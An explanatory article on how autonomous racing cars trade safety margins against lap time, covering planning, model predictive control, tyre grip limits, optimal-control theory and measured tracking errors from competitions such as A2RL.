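# Safety margins and minimum-time driving in autonomous vehicle control

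## How an automated car plans and drives near its limits

Many times a second, an automated car's software estimates where the car is and how it is moving, chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, and turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The *minimum-time trajectory* is the path and speed profile that covers a stretch of road in the least time that the limits of road and car allow. It uses the full width of the road and the full grip of the tyres, which leaves no spare room or grip to correct small errors. Engineers therefore build in a *safety margin*, a distance or a share of grip that the plan deliberately leaves unused. Reducing this margin saves time but increases the risk that the car leaves the road.

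Much of the precise work on the trade-off between safety margins and speed comes from autonomous racing, where universities and companies enter full-size driverless racing cars. A team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the first event of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) in April 2024. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning software, from the sensors to the brakes.

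### From sensors to brakes

The software first performs *state estimation*, which calculates the car's position, speed, heading and acceleration. The TUM car carried a satellite receiver, an inertial unit that measured acceleration and rotation, an optical speed sensor, radar, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Satellite coverage failed on several parts of the Yas Marina Circuit in Abu Dhabi, so the software also matched the lidar and radar measurements to a map the team had made beforehand. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs each measurement by its uncertainty, combined the data into one estimate. When a sensor drops out or comes back, that estimate can still drift slightly, and the rest of the software then wrongly registers a sideways movement.

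The next component is the *planner*, the software that decides the car's path and speed. Before the race, TUM ran an optimisation to compute the raceline, the minimum-time trajectory for a whole lap with no other cars on the track. During the race, a local planner generated a large set of candidate trajectories, each four seconds long, or 280 metres at the car's top speed of about 70 metres per second. It discarded candidates that bent too sharply, left the track, broke a speed limit from race control or needed clearly more acceleration than the tyres could supply. It then scored the rest on six weighted terms, including distance from the raceline, speed and collision risk, and output the best one.

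The *tracking controller* compares this trajectory with the car's estimated state and calculates the accelerations needed to follow it. Low-level controllers convert those accelerations into a steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. They mainly calculate in advance which commands should produce the desired accelerations, then correct any remaining error. Traction control and anti-lock braking come last in the chain and intervene when a wheel's slip passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the plan.

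Each link in the chain works with different information. The TUM planner had the raceline, a map of grip around the track and predictions for the other cars, but it represented its own car as a single point with limits on its acceleration. Its model left out steering delay and weight transfer between axles. The tracking controller modeled the car's motion in more detail but looked less far ahead along the track. The planner usually receives no information about how well the controller is doing. Schwehn, Langmann and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Informed Constraint Adaptation in Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Racing*, point out that planners generally assume perfect tracking, meaning that the car will drive the plan exactly.

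On the TUM car's fastest prequalification lap, the *tracking error*, the difference between the planned and the driven position, stayed below one metre everywhere except in one turn, while the car braked and cornered at around 20 metres per second squared, or twice the acceleration of gravity. That is accurate driving at such speeds, but the error is far too large for a plan that places the wheels on the edge of the track.

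The usual remedy is to give the planner a narrower track than the real one. Schwehn and colleagues call the whole road surface the *drivable area* and the part where the planner may place the car the *plannable area*. In the simplest arrangement, the plannable area leaves out a fixed strip along each edge. If a track is 12 metres wide and each strip is half a metre, the planner works with 11 metres, but the controller may still use all 12 to correct an error.

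### The limits a plan must respect

Engineers write each limit into the planning problem as a *constraint*, a condition the plan must satisfy. The edge of the road is the simplest limit to include because a survey can locate it in advance. A plan normally describes the path of the car's centre of mass, so the constraint must lie inside the edge by about half the distance between the left and right wheels.

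The engine and brakes limit how quickly a car can change speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, so at full power an engine pushes half as hard at 60 metres per second as at 30. The engine therefore limits acceleration on a fast straight, while the tyres usually limit it out of a slow corner. The racing cars in Abu Dhabi had carbon brakes, whose performance depends heavily on temperature, so TUM added a controller that applied light brake pressure to warm them.

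Other vehicles are a different sort of constraint because the car has to forecast their positions. The TUM software predicted a single trajectory for each opponent, assuming that rivals would also drive close to the fastest line. In a two-car round of the 2024 competition, an opponent braked earlier than predicted before a pair of corners, and the TUM car, which was planning to follow it through, collided with it. A car can keep the required distance from an opponent's predicted position and still hit the opponent if the prediction is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that one predicted trajectory cannot cover the range of things an opponent may do.

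### Tyre grip

A car brakes, accelerates and corners through the horizontal forces between its four tyres and the road. The maximum force a tyre can produce depends on how hard the car presses it down and on the friction between rubber and surface. All three actions share this limit, so a tyre that is braking as hard as it can has no grip left for turning.

If one plots the lengthwise force on one axis and the sideways force on the other, the possible combinations fill an ellipse, the *friction ellipse*. Its outline is the *grip limit*. To express how near the limit a car is, Gulisano, Masoni and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance-aware minimum-time planning strategies for motorsport vehicles with probabilistic safety certificates*, use a *saturation ratio* for each axle:

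S = (X / (μ₁Z))² + (Y / (μ₂Z))²

Here X is the braking or driving force, Y the cornering force and Z the vertical load on the axle, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the lengthwise and sideways friction coefficients. S is 0 when the tyres transmit no horizontal force and 1 when they are on the ellipse. For example, an axle that uses 60 per cent of its braking capacity and 80 per cent of its cornering capacity has S = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so it is at the limit even though it is below capacity in each direction. S is the square of the fraction of available grip in use, so a value of 0.81 means that the axle uses 90 per cent of its grip.

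None of the quantities in the denominator is constant. Braking moves load from the rear axle to the front, and on a racing car the air also presses the body down with a force that grows with the square of speed. More load gives more grip, but at a diminishing rate, because the friction coefficient falls somewhat as the load rises. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, grip commonly varies by 50 per cent around a race track, and cold tyres grip less well than warm ones. The planner must therefore work with estimates of μ₁ and μ₂, and because these are squared, a small percentage error in both roughly doubles in the saturation ratio. If a plan has a ratio of 0.9 and the road offers 10 per cent less grip than the software assumed, the true ratio is 0.9 / 0.81, or about 1.11, and the car cannot follow the plan.

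What happens at the limit depends on how a tyre produces cornering force in the first place. A rolling tyre pushes sideways only when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it is travelling. The angle between the two is the *slip angle*. At small angles the force grows almost in proportion to the angle. The curve then flattens and reaches a peak, at roughly 6 to 10 degrees for an ordinary road tyre and at around 3 degrees for some Formula 1 tyres, and beyond the peak it falls. Vehicle engineers usually describe this shape with the Magic Formula, an empirical equation associated with the tyre researcher Hans Pacejka:

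Y = D sin(C arctan(Bα − E(Bα − arctan(Bα))))

In this equation, α is the slip angle, D sets the peak height, and engineers choose the constants B, C and E to fit the curve to measurements of a particular tyre.

Driving at the limit is dangerous as well as difficult because of the falling part of the curve. Before the peak, a driver or controller can get more cornering force by steering more, but past the peak, steering more reduces the force. If the front axle passes the peak first, the car runs wide (understeer), and if the rear axle does, the car begins to spin (oversteer). For this reason Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks*, discourage their controller from letting either axle's slip angle go past the peak.

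Software often replaces the ellipse with a straight-edged shape to speed up the calculation, but this can add a hidden safety margin by leaving some grip unused. Inside a circular grip limit, a diamond allows only 71 per cent of the available grip when a car brakes and corners equally hard, while a regular octagon always allows at least 92 per cent. TUM's earlier controller used a diamond, and the team's lap times improved significantly when it switched to an octagon.

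### How model predictive control works

Many planners and tracking controllers for racing cars use *model predictive control* (MPC), which optimises the next few seconds of driving, applies the first command, then optimises again. Bongard and colleagues built an MPC tracking controller and tested it in a detailed simulation of the Monza circuit in Italy, at speeds of up to 255 kilometres per hour.

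1. It takes the latest estimate of the car's state: the distance from the planned path, the heading error, the speed forwards and sideways, the rate of turning, and the present positions of steering, throttle and brake.
2. It predicts. The *prediction horizon*, the length of time over which it looks ahead, is 2.16 seconds, in 36 steps of 60 milliseconds. A *model* of the car, here one that merges the two wheels of each axle into one and includes the tyre curve, gives the car's motion for any sequence of commands.
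3. It scores each predicted motion with an *objective*, a sum of penalties. Distance from the planned path and deviation from the planned speed add to the penalty, as do abrupt changes in cornering and commands that change quickly.
4. It restricts the search with constraints: the bounds on the path, the range of the steering and pedals, the octagon of permitted accelerations and the slip angles. The speed at the end of the horizon may also not exceed the planned speed there, so that the car does not arrive too fast at a corner that lies beyond the prediction.
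5. It applies only the first part of the best sequence. Ten milliseconds later it starts again from a new state estimate.

This repetition makes the method a form of feedback. Each cycle starts from the car's measured position, so an error in one prediction does not simply accumulate in the next. The controller has 10 milliseconds to compute each cycle and needed 3.4 on average, partly because it does not solve the full problem every time. It starts from the previous answer and solves one simplified version, on the assumption that little changes in a hundredth of a second.

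Constraints in MPC are often not strict. If the car has already slid beyond a bound, there may be no sequence of commands that satisfies every constraint, and a solver that enforced them all strictly would return no usable answer. Bongard and colleagues therefore let the controller exceed most limits, with a heavy penalty for doing so. The basic form of MPC also computes a *nominal plan*, which assumes that the model is exact and nothing disturbs the car. The next cycle can correct an error only if enough road and grip remain, and a nominal plan sets aside neither. Bongard and colleagues add a reserve that grows with the predicted uncertainty.

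Slowing from 70 to 30 metres per second at a steady 20 metres per second squared takes two seconds, which is nearly the whole of this controller's horizon. The controller therefore relies on the planner, which has a longer horizon, to choose the braking point.

MPC can also plan the trajectory. The planner of Schwehn and colleagues minimises travel time over the stretch ahead instead of following the raceline. It calculates this time by adding up the time needed for each metre, which is one divided by the speed along the track. Small additional penalties discourage jerky driving and excess speed. The model is again a point mass, and the constraints are the grip limit, any speed caps and the plannable area. In simulation, the median solution time was 25 milliseconds. A car with this planner and an MPC tracking controller solves two optimisation problems side by side, and the second tracks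 the trajectory from the first.

### Racing and ordinary driving

On a race track, the objective is almost entirely to minimise time, though race control can impose speed limits or forbid overtaking, and a car that tries to pass has to respect the right of way. On a public road, the planner weighs progress against comfort, traffic law and the risk to other people, and saving a second matters very little. Ordinary driving also uses only a small part of the tyres' grip. A car approaches the limit of grip when something unexpected happens, such as ice on a bend or a pedestrian stepping out.

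Racing is the main test bed for safety margins because too much caution slows the lap and too little leads to a crash, whereas on a road excess caution can be hard to distinguish from courteous driving. Race cars also take the same corners repeatedly, so engineers can compare margins under similar conditions, and no one is in the car if a margin proves too small.

In 2024 the TUM car lapped within 10 per cent of the time of Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver. NTU (2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, reports that the league's organisers put the gap between their cars and a professional driver at about 10 seconds a lap in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025. *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, from TUM's robotics institute, MIRMI, gives the best laps in 2025 as 57.57 seconds for Kvyat and 59.1 for the car. The 2024 laps took about twice as long, so part of the fall in seconds comes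 from the shorter lap. As a share of lap time, the gap still narrowed from a little under 10 per cent to under 3.

These comparisons concern a car with clear track around it, so they give much less information about margins to other vehicles. In September 2026 the league held its first race outside the United Arab Emirates, at Imola in Italy, with five cars capable of more than 250 kilometres per hour. Al Zaabi (2026), in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut*, reports that the winner finished the 12-lap race almost 11 seconds ahead of the field, and that two of the other four cars collided with each other.

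## Computing the fastest trajectory and finding where it touches the limits

A raceline's path and speed profile depend on each other, because a wider line through a corner allows a higher speed but is often longer. Engineers calculated speeds, braking distances and gear changes for Formula One cars as early as the late 1950s. *Minimum-lap-time optimization and simulation* (Massaro and Limebeer, 2021) reviews the methods that followed.

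### The minimum-lap-time problem

The objective is the lap time T, the sum of the times for each short distance ds around the circuit:

T = ∫ ds / ṡ

Here s is the distance along the centre line of the track, and ṡ, the rate at which the car advances along that line, differs slightly from the car's own speed V. If the car is n metres to the inside of the centre line and points at an angle χ to it, then

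ṡ = V cos χ / (1 − nκ)

where κ is the curvature of the centre line, or one divided by its radius. On a bend with a radius of 25 metres, a car 5 metres inside the centre line has nκ = 0.2, so it advances 25 per cent faster than its own speed. This is the benefit of a short line.

Nearly all modern methods describe the car's motion as a function of distance instead of time, because the lap's length and the position of the track edges at each point are known in advance, while the lap time is not.

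The constraints include the equations of motion, which link the car's state at one point to its state at the next, given the steering, throttle and brake commands. Inequalities keep the car between the track edges and within the limits of grip and power. For a flying lap, the car must also start and finish in the same state. Otherwise, the computed lap could end too fast for the first corner of the next one.

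The fastest trajectory is hard to compute directly because it is a whole curve of positions and speeds rather than a few numbers. Engineers either solve for the path and the speed separately or solve for both together numerically.

### Path first, speed second

Suppose the path is already known. On a flat bend of radius ρ, tyres with friction coefficient μ can hold the car up to a speed of

v = √(μgρ)

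where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A bend with twice the radius therefore allows about 41 per cent more speed. Kapania, Subosits and Gerdes (2019), in *A Sequential Two-Step Algorithm for Fast Generation of Vehicle Racing Trajectories*, turn this formula into a full speed profile in three passes.

1. At every point, they calculate the speed at which cornering alone would use all the grip.
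2. They move forwards along the path and let the car accelerate as hard as the engine and the remaining grip allow. Over a step of length Δs with acceleration a, the speed rises from v to √(v² + 2aΔs). Wherever this exceeds the cornering speed from the first pass, they keep the lower value.
3. They move backwards from the end of the path and do the same for braking. This pass finds the braking points, because the speed at each point now depends on the corners that follow.

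Velenis and Tsiotras prove in *Minimum-Time Travel for a Vehicle with Acceleration Limits* that this kind of construction gives the fastest possible speed profile for a point mass on a given path. The profile is as high as possible at every point, because a car going faster anywhere would either have had to exceed its acceleration limit to reach that speed or be unable to slow down for what comes next.

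A test of the method on the Silverstone circuit used rough limits for a Formula One car of 16 m/s² for acceleration, 18 for braking and 30 for cornering. The computed lap took 82.7 seconds, against 85.8 for the best of three measured laps. The lap record at the time was 78.2 seconds, faster than the computed minimum, which holds only for the limits in the model. The model left out downforce, among other things. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (2026) makes the same point about the path, which is slower on the real car if it was optimised with a wrong vehicle model.

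The remaining task is to choose the path. For example, a 90-degree bend between two straights might have a friction coefficient of 1 and let the car's centre move between radii of 20 and 30 metres. On the centre line, whose radius is 25 metres, the car can corner at up to 15.7 metres per second.

The widest arc starts at the outer edge before the bend, touches the inner edge halfway round and returns to the outer edge after it. By halfway the arc has turned through 45 degrees and moved sideways by 30 − 20 cos 45°, or 15.9 metres. An arc of radius R moves sideways by R(1 − cos 45°) in the same turn. Setting the two equal gives

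R = 20 + 10 / (1 − cos 45°) = 54.1 metres

The car can drive this 85-metre arc at 23.0 metres per second, which takes 3.69 seconds. The arc begins 24 metres before the bend and ends 24 metres after it. Over the same stretch, the centre line is 87.5 metres long and takes 5.59 seconds at the cornering speed for that line.

Both times assume a constant speed. This overstates the time for the centre line, where a real car would brake and accelerate on the two short straights. If it could do both at 1 g, it would enter and leave the stretch at 26.8 metres per second and take about 4.8 seconds, which is still more than a second slower than the arc. A real car on the wide line would also vary its speed, so its best path differs somewhat from a single arc.

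In this bend the widest arc is also slightly shorter than the centre line. Elsewhere the shortest and widest paths conflict, and the fastest path is a compromise between them. Many teams nevertheless choose the path with the least total curvature and then compute the speed along it. This approach is quicker to calculate and needs fewer measurements of the car, according to *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), a survey of autonomous racing. *Spline-Based Minimum-Curvature Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that TUM used this approach extensively in Roborace and the Indy Autonomous Challenge, two earlier competitions for driverless cars.

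Kapania and colleagues started from the centre line of the 4.5-kilometre Thunderhill circuit in California and alternated between computing a speed profile for the current path and finding a less curved path for a car driving at those speeds. The lap time stopped improving after four or five rounds of about half a minute each. The comparison method, which minimised lap time directly, took several hours.

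| Thunderhill lap times (seconds) | Predicted | Driven |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating path and speed | 136.4 | 138.6 |
| Direct minimisation of lap time | 136.7 | 139.2 |
| Professional driver | – | 137.7 |

A driverless Audi TTS drove both computed laps. They were slower than predicted, partly because the team planned them, for safety, with a friction coefficient of 0.90 on a track that offered about 0.95. The result supports using the least-curvature path as a shortcut, but it does not show that this path is the fastest. The direct method could only build its path from a fixed number of simple curves and may have found only a local optimum. The direct method was clearly better in one steep downhill right-hander, because its path stayed near the inside edge while the least-curvature path ran to the outside.

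### Solving for path and speed together

The most common way to optimise both at once is *direct collocation*. Engineers divide the track into hundreds or thousands of short intervals and use simple polynomials to describe the car's speed, position and heading in each one. At a few points per interval, the slope of each polynomial must equal the rate of change given by the equations of motion. The polynomials must also join without a jump between neighbouring intervals. The limits of the road and car apply at the grid points.

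The result is one large system of equations and inequalities. A general-purpose solver adjusts all the unknowns at once until every condition holds and no small change would shorten the lap. Only the finished solution has to obey the equations of motion, so the laps the solver tries along the way may be physically impossible.

These problems are large, but they stay manageable because each condition involves only a few neighbouring unknowns. *A Lie Group-Based Race Car Model for Systematic Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports a full lap of the Nürburgring with 1,500 intervals and 69,011 unknowns. The solver took 98 seconds to find a 666.3-second lap. *A 2-DOF MultiBody Track Joint for Race Car Optimization* (2026) applied collocation to a detailed multibody car model on the Singapore circuit, starting from a guess that required no knowledge of the track except its length.

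*Multiple shooting*, a closely related method, simulates the car's motion through each segment from a guessed starting state, then adjusts the guesses and commands until the segments connect. *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds* (2026) uses it to minimize time in both racing and collision avoidance. The wheels must stay within their slip limits in racing, but the planner can relax this constraint for collision avoidance.

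Another method is to calculate a *g-g diagram*, which shows the combinations of braking, driving and cornering acceleration that the car can sustain at each speed, and then optimise the path of a point mass whose accelerations must stay within the diagram. According to Massaro and Limebeer, this is about ten times faster than optimising a full dynamic model and about ten times slower than computing the speed for a fixed path.

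The simplification introduces errors when the car changes direction. A car that switches from a left turn to a right turn must stop rotating one way and start rotating the other, which requires unbalanced forces on the front and rear axles. Van Koutrik (2015) explains in *Optimal Control for Race Car Minimum Time Maneuvering* that the car cannot reach its steady cornering limit during that transition. In one comparison that Massaro and Limebeer cite, a steady-state calculation on the line from a full dynamic optimisation gave a lap time that differed from the optimisation's by 2.3 seconds.

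None of these solvers guarantees the fastest possible trajectory. When van Koutrik varied the mass of a simulated car in a hairpin, the solver sometimes converged to a slower type of trajectory and sometimes to a faster one. A computed optimum is therefore the best among similar trajectories, and engineers often restart the calculation from a good earlier solution.

### Why the fastest plan lies on its limits

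A minimum-time plan must meet at least one limit exactly, except at isolated moments such as the switch from throttle to brake. Engineers call a limit that the plan meets exactly an *active constraint*. If the car had grip, engine power and braking power to spare on some stretch, and no speed limit applied, it could accelerate slightly harder over the first half and brake slightly harder over the second. It would then reach the end of the stretch sooner at the same speed, so the original plan would not have been the fastest.

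The formal version uses *Lagrange multipliers*, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Write all the unknowns of the plan as x and each limit as gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. For grip, for example, g is the saturation ratio minus one. At the optimum, there is a multiplier λᵢ for each limit such that

∇T + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0

λᵢ ≥ 0, gᵢ ≤ 0 and λᵢgᵢ = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to every unknown. The first line means that any small change that would shorten the lap must also break an active limit. The product λᵢgᵢ = 0 means that at least one of the two is zero, so a limit with room to spare always has a multiplier of zero. (This leaves aside the equations of motion, which have multipliers of their own.)

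The size of the multiplier λᵢ measures how sensitive the minimum time is to the limit. Relaxing the limit by a small amount ε, so that gᵢ ≤ ε, would reduce the minimum time by about λᵢε, and tightening it would increase the time at the same rate. If the multiplier is zero, a little more grip, power or road at that point would save no time.

In van Koutrik's hairpin, the fastest trajectory briefly pushed the front or rear tyres past the point of peak force. The car was also unstable on parts of the trajectory, so a small disturbance would have grown without corrections to the planned steering.

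### Full throttle, then full brake

A simple example has an exact solution. A car starts from rest, must stop at a wall 50 metres away, and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². The fastest plan is to accelerate fully for 25 metres and brake fully for the other 25. The car reaches √(2 × 8 × 25) = 20 m/s at the midpoint, and each half takes 2.5 seconds, so the run takes 5.0 seconds.

The proof uses *Pontryagin's principle*, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s for problems in which a command varies over time. Let s be the distance covered, v the speed and u the commanded acceleration, between −8 and 8. The principle combines the passing of time with the rates of change of s and v in one expression, the *Hamiltonian*:

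H = 1 + pv + qu

The weights p and q are multipliers for the equations of motion. They measure how the remaining time would change if the car were one metre further on (p) or one metre per second faster (q). Three rules determine the solution:

- At every moment, the best command is the one that makes H as small as possible. Since u appears only in the term qu, this means u = 8 when q is negative and u = −8 when q is positive.
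- The weights change over time according to dp/dt = −∂H/∂s = 0 and dq/dt = −∂H/∂v = −p. So p is constant, and q follows a straight line.
- Because the arrival time is free, H is zero throughout.

Because q changes linearly with time, it crosses zero at most once, so the command switches at most once. At the switch, q is zero and v is 20, which gives p = −0.05. At the start, v is zero and u is 8, which gives q = −0.125. From there q rises by 0.05 per second, reaching zero after 2.5 seconds and +0.125 at the wall.

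These numbers measure how an extra metre per second would change the total time. At the start it would save an eighth of a second, halfway through it would make no difference, and at the wall it would add an eighth of a second because the car would still have to lose the extra speed.

While the car is braking, q is also the price of the brake limit at that moment. It starts at zero and is highest at the wall. Added up over the 2.5 seconds of braking, the price comes to 0.156 seconds for each m/s² of braking power. The exact formula for the travel time over a distance d, with acceleration a and braking b, confirms it:

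T = √(2d(1/a + 1/b))

Raising b from 8 to 9 cuts the run to 4.86 seconds. This saves 0.141 seconds, slightly less than the estimated 0.156, because the rate used for the estimate is exact only for very small changes in b.

Control theorists call this pattern *bang-bang control*, because the command jumps from one extreme to the other. Velenis and Tsiotras show that it also holds on a curved path, as long as the car is below its cornering speed. "Full throttle" then means all the forward force that the tyres have left after cornering:

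dv/dt = u a √(1 − (v²/(ρc))²), with u between −1 and 1

where a is the greatest acceleration in a straight line and c the greatest cornering acceleration. On any stretch whose curvature only rises, only falls or stays the same, there is at most one switch, from full acceleration to full braking. Coasting between the two always wastes time in this model.

### Exceptions to full throttle and full brake

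Pontryagin's principle determines the command only when the command's coefficient, q in the example, is not zero. A stretch on which the coefficient stays at zero is called a *singular arc*. The run to the wall cannot have one. If q were zero over some interval, its slope −p would also be zero, so H would equal 1, but H must be 0.

A speed limit changes that. Massaro and Limebeer describe a long straight with a speed cap, where the fastest way to drive is to accelerate at full power up to the cap, hold it with just enough power to overcome drag, and brake at the last moment. If the car heading for the wall may not exceed 15 metres per second, it accelerates for 14 metres, holds that speed for 22 metres and brakes for 14, taking 5.21 seconds in total. In the middle part, the car is at the speed cap, but neither the engine nor the brakes are at their limits.

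A bend of constant radius has a similar effect. Once the car reaches the cornering speed √(μgρ), the tyres have no grip left for braking or driving, and the best plan is to hold that speed until shortly before the bend ends or the car must brake for the next corner. The wide arc in the 90-degree bend is an example. On bends whose radius keeps changing, the car reaches its cornering speed only for an instant.

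Software also deliberately departs from full throttle and full brake, because sudden switches cause numerical trouble for many solvers and no real brake responds instantly. Engineers add a small penalty on the square of each command to the objective. In the run to the wall, a penalty of 0.001u² per second replaces the jump with a steady transition of about 0.6 seconds. This lengthens the run by only about 0.01 seconds but lowers the peak speed from 20 to roughly 19 metres per second. The planner in *On Disturbance-Aware Minimum-Time Trajectory Planning* (2025) similarly includes a small penalty for abrupt steering, so that a human driver can follow the plan.

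As a side effect, this kind of smoothing leaves a little grip or power unused near each switch. The amount depends on the penalty, not on how far the car might deviate from the plan.

The most common exception is a straight on which engine power limits the car instead of grip. In the model of the Audi at Thunderhill, the engine could push with at most 3,750 newtons, which accelerates a 1,500-kilogram car at 2.5 m/s². That is only 27 per cent of the roughly 9.3 m/s² the tyres could have transmitted, so slightly more grip there would not have shortened the lap, but slightly more engine power would have. The exact path also matters less on such stretches. Kapania and colleagues found that their two computed lines lay metres apart on the straights, with little effect on the lap time.

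Even a Formula One car is limited by power on straights and at corner entry and exit, and by grip in the middle of corners. *Low-level Online Control of the Formula 1 Power Unit* (2023) describes a controller with a separate objective for each case. It maximises speed where power is the limit, and only has to deliver the requested power where grip is the limit.

A per-lap energy limit complicates the rule further. Under the 2014 Formula One rules, the battery could supply the drive motor with at most 4 megajoules per lap at up to 120 kilowatts, enough for 33 seconds of full electric power. The optimisation then has to find where on the lap using that energy saves the most time. In a hybrid sports car simulated at Mugello, the battery mainly helped in the first part of each acceleration and recharged under braking. *Solution Methods for Infinite-Dimensional Generalized Disjunctive Programming*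 (2026) treats the 2026 power units similarly, with four power modes that arise as the cases of Pontryagin's principle.

### Reading a solved lap

A solver that has found the fastest lap also returns a multiplier for every limit at every grid point. Plotting the multipliers along the track shows where each limit lengthens the lap. If the multiplier for grip is above zero at some point, better tyres would shorten the lap, and if the multiplier for a track edge is above zero, a wider road there would shorten it. On the wide arc through the 90-degree bend, the car is at the grip limit all the way round but touches the track edges only at the entry, the midpoint and the exit. Moving the inner edge anywhere other than the midpoint would not change the trajectory, as long as the edge stayed clear of the arc.

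Gulisano, Masoni and Gabiccini made such a map for grip in *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026). They computed the fastest trajectory of a 300-kilogram student racing car through a sector of the Barcelona-Catalunya circuit with one slow and one fast turn. The problem had 140 grid intervals and 4,203 unknowns, and a laptop solved it in 28 seconds.

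They then sorted the grid points using two measurements. The first was the multiplier of the grip limit on each axle. A point counted as *critical* if the multiplier on either axle was above a small tolerance. The tolerance was needed because solvers of this type approach the limits from the inside and return tiny positive multipliers even where a limit isn't reached. The second measurement was the distance from the grip limit, taken from the axle closer to it. Of the remaining points, those nearest the limit counted as *near-critical*, up to a preset number.

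Of the 140 grid points, 48 (34.3 per cent) were critical or near-critical. Both axles reached the grip limit in the slow turn. From shortly after that turn to the end of the sector, the grip limit was inactive, even in the fast turn. Some other limit must set the pace there, but a map of grip alone does not show which one.

The near-critical points are needed because a multiplier measures only a limit's effect on time. An axle at 99 per cent of the saturation limit has a multiplier of zero, just like one at 20 per cent, but a small disturbance could push the first over the limit. Gulisano and colleagues therefore used both groups of points to decide where a plan needs a margin.

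Schwehn and colleagues divide the Yas Marina Circuit into stretches where the raceline runs close to the left edge, close to the right edge, or close to neither. In a left turn, the line is near the left edge at the middle of the corner and near the right edge at the entry and exit. In these places, an extra half metre of road would save the most time, and a car that strays toward the near edge has the least room.

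## Measuring how far the car strays and what an error costs at the limit

A driverless car never follows its plan exactly. Engineers measure each cause of deviation separately, because an error in the car's estimated position needs a different fix from a weak brake.

### Sources of error

Under open sky, a satellite receiver with correction signals can locate a car to within a few centimetres, but it is much less accurate where buildings block or reflect the signals. *Environment-Aware Learning of Smooth GNSS Covariance Dynamics for Autonomous Racing* (2026) reconstructs the path a racing car drove at Laguna Seca in California, using lidar scans, inertial data and, only where reception was reliable, satellite positions. The reconstruction could therefore serve as a reference for judging the live satellite signal everywhere else.

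Without such a reference, a position error does not appear in the car's log. If the software estimates that the car is 0.3 metres to the left of its true position, the controller steers to put the estimated position on the planned line. The real car then drives 0.3 metres to the right of the line, but the logged tracking error is zero.

Delay matters because the car keeps moving while the software calculates and the hardware responds. At 70 metres per second, it covers 0.7 metres in a hundredth of a second. Engineers measure the delay as the time between a command and the response of the wheels or brake pressure. In *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing*, Raji, Sacco and colleagues (2026) describe the car of Unimore Racing, the team of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy. They trace part of its deviation to turbo lag, the time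 a turbocharger needs to build up pressure, which they left out of their model.

Actuators can also deliver the wrong amount of force, which can be detected by comparing planned and measured speed. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) reports a steady speed error of about 2.5 metres per second for Indiana University's car on the Indianapolis oval. *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (Jardali, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error was about 4 metres per second in a later race at Las Vegas. A car that enters a bend at 76 metres per second instead of 72 needs 11 per cent more sideways acceleration to hold the same line.

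Engineers check a tyre model by comparing it with logged forces. Jardali and colleagues calculated the sideways force on each axle from the measured acceleration, plotted it against the slip angle and fitted the Magic Formula, discarding outliers until the fit settled. They used data from a lap at 56 metres per second in Indianapolis, then raced at more than 71 metres per second in Las Vegas after some further tuning in practice. Their model also ignored the car's lopsided weight distribution for oval racing.

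Grip is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can find a tyre's maximum force without reaching it. TUM raised the car's target acceleration in small steps, starting in slow corners and in corners with wide run-off areas. The team recorded what the tyres had sustained at each temperature and used the results to model tyre warm-up. Rubber and debris change the grip from place to place, and few cars drive far from the raceline, so Hoffmann and colleagues assigned lower grip to the parts of their map away from it. Measurements in the wet are scarcer. *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026) reports that the five teams completed 38 laps between them with a new wet-weather kit before the Imola race.

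A controller that allows for errors needs bounds on their size. Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2026), in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, assume that the peak tyre force differs from the model by at most 2.5 per cent. They add disturbance forces of up to 150 newtons, partly to represent actuator delays and gear changes. They keep the grip range narrow to avoid excessively cautious driving, so it does not cover a 5 per cent loss of grip.

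### Tracking errors on full-size cars

The table lists sideways tracking errors from full-size cars. The Las Vegas figures come from *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025), another account of Indiana University's software. Negative and positive errors are on opposite sides of the planned line.

| Car and track | Speed (km/h) | Sideways error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana, Indianapolis oval, first lap | 180 | −1.0 to 0.6 |
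| Indiana, Indianapolis oval, third lap | 202 | −1.4 to 0.8 |
| Indiana, Las Vegas oval | up to 260 | −1.6 to −0.4 |
| Indiana, Las Vegas road course | up to 191 | −0.6 to 0.5 |
| TUM, Yas Marina, 2024 | up to 250 | under 1.0, except in one turn |
| Unimore, Yas Marina | – | within 0.4 |

At Indianapolis, a 12 per cent rise in speed widened the range from 1.6 to 2.2 metres. Comparisons between teams are less reliable, because the error depends on the line from which a team measures it. Many planners start each new plan from the car's measured position. Raji and colleagues point out that this resets the tracking error to zero at every cycle, so a car can drift across the track while its logged error stays small. Their planner normally continues from its previous plan, as if the car had followed it perfectly, and restarts from the measured position only when the error exceeds a threshold or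 the objective changes. The 0.4 metres therefore measures how well the controller follows a plan that is not normally reset to the car's position.

### Repeatable and random error

Suppose a car drives many laps, and e is its sideways error at a distance s along lap number i. Engineers can split the error into two parts:

e(i, s) = m(s) + r(i, s)

The *repeatable error* m(s) is the average error over all laps at point s on the track, and the *random error* r(i, s) is the error that remains on lap i. The planner can cancel the repeatable error by aiming to the opposite side, but it can't predict the direction of the random error, so it can only leave spare room for it.

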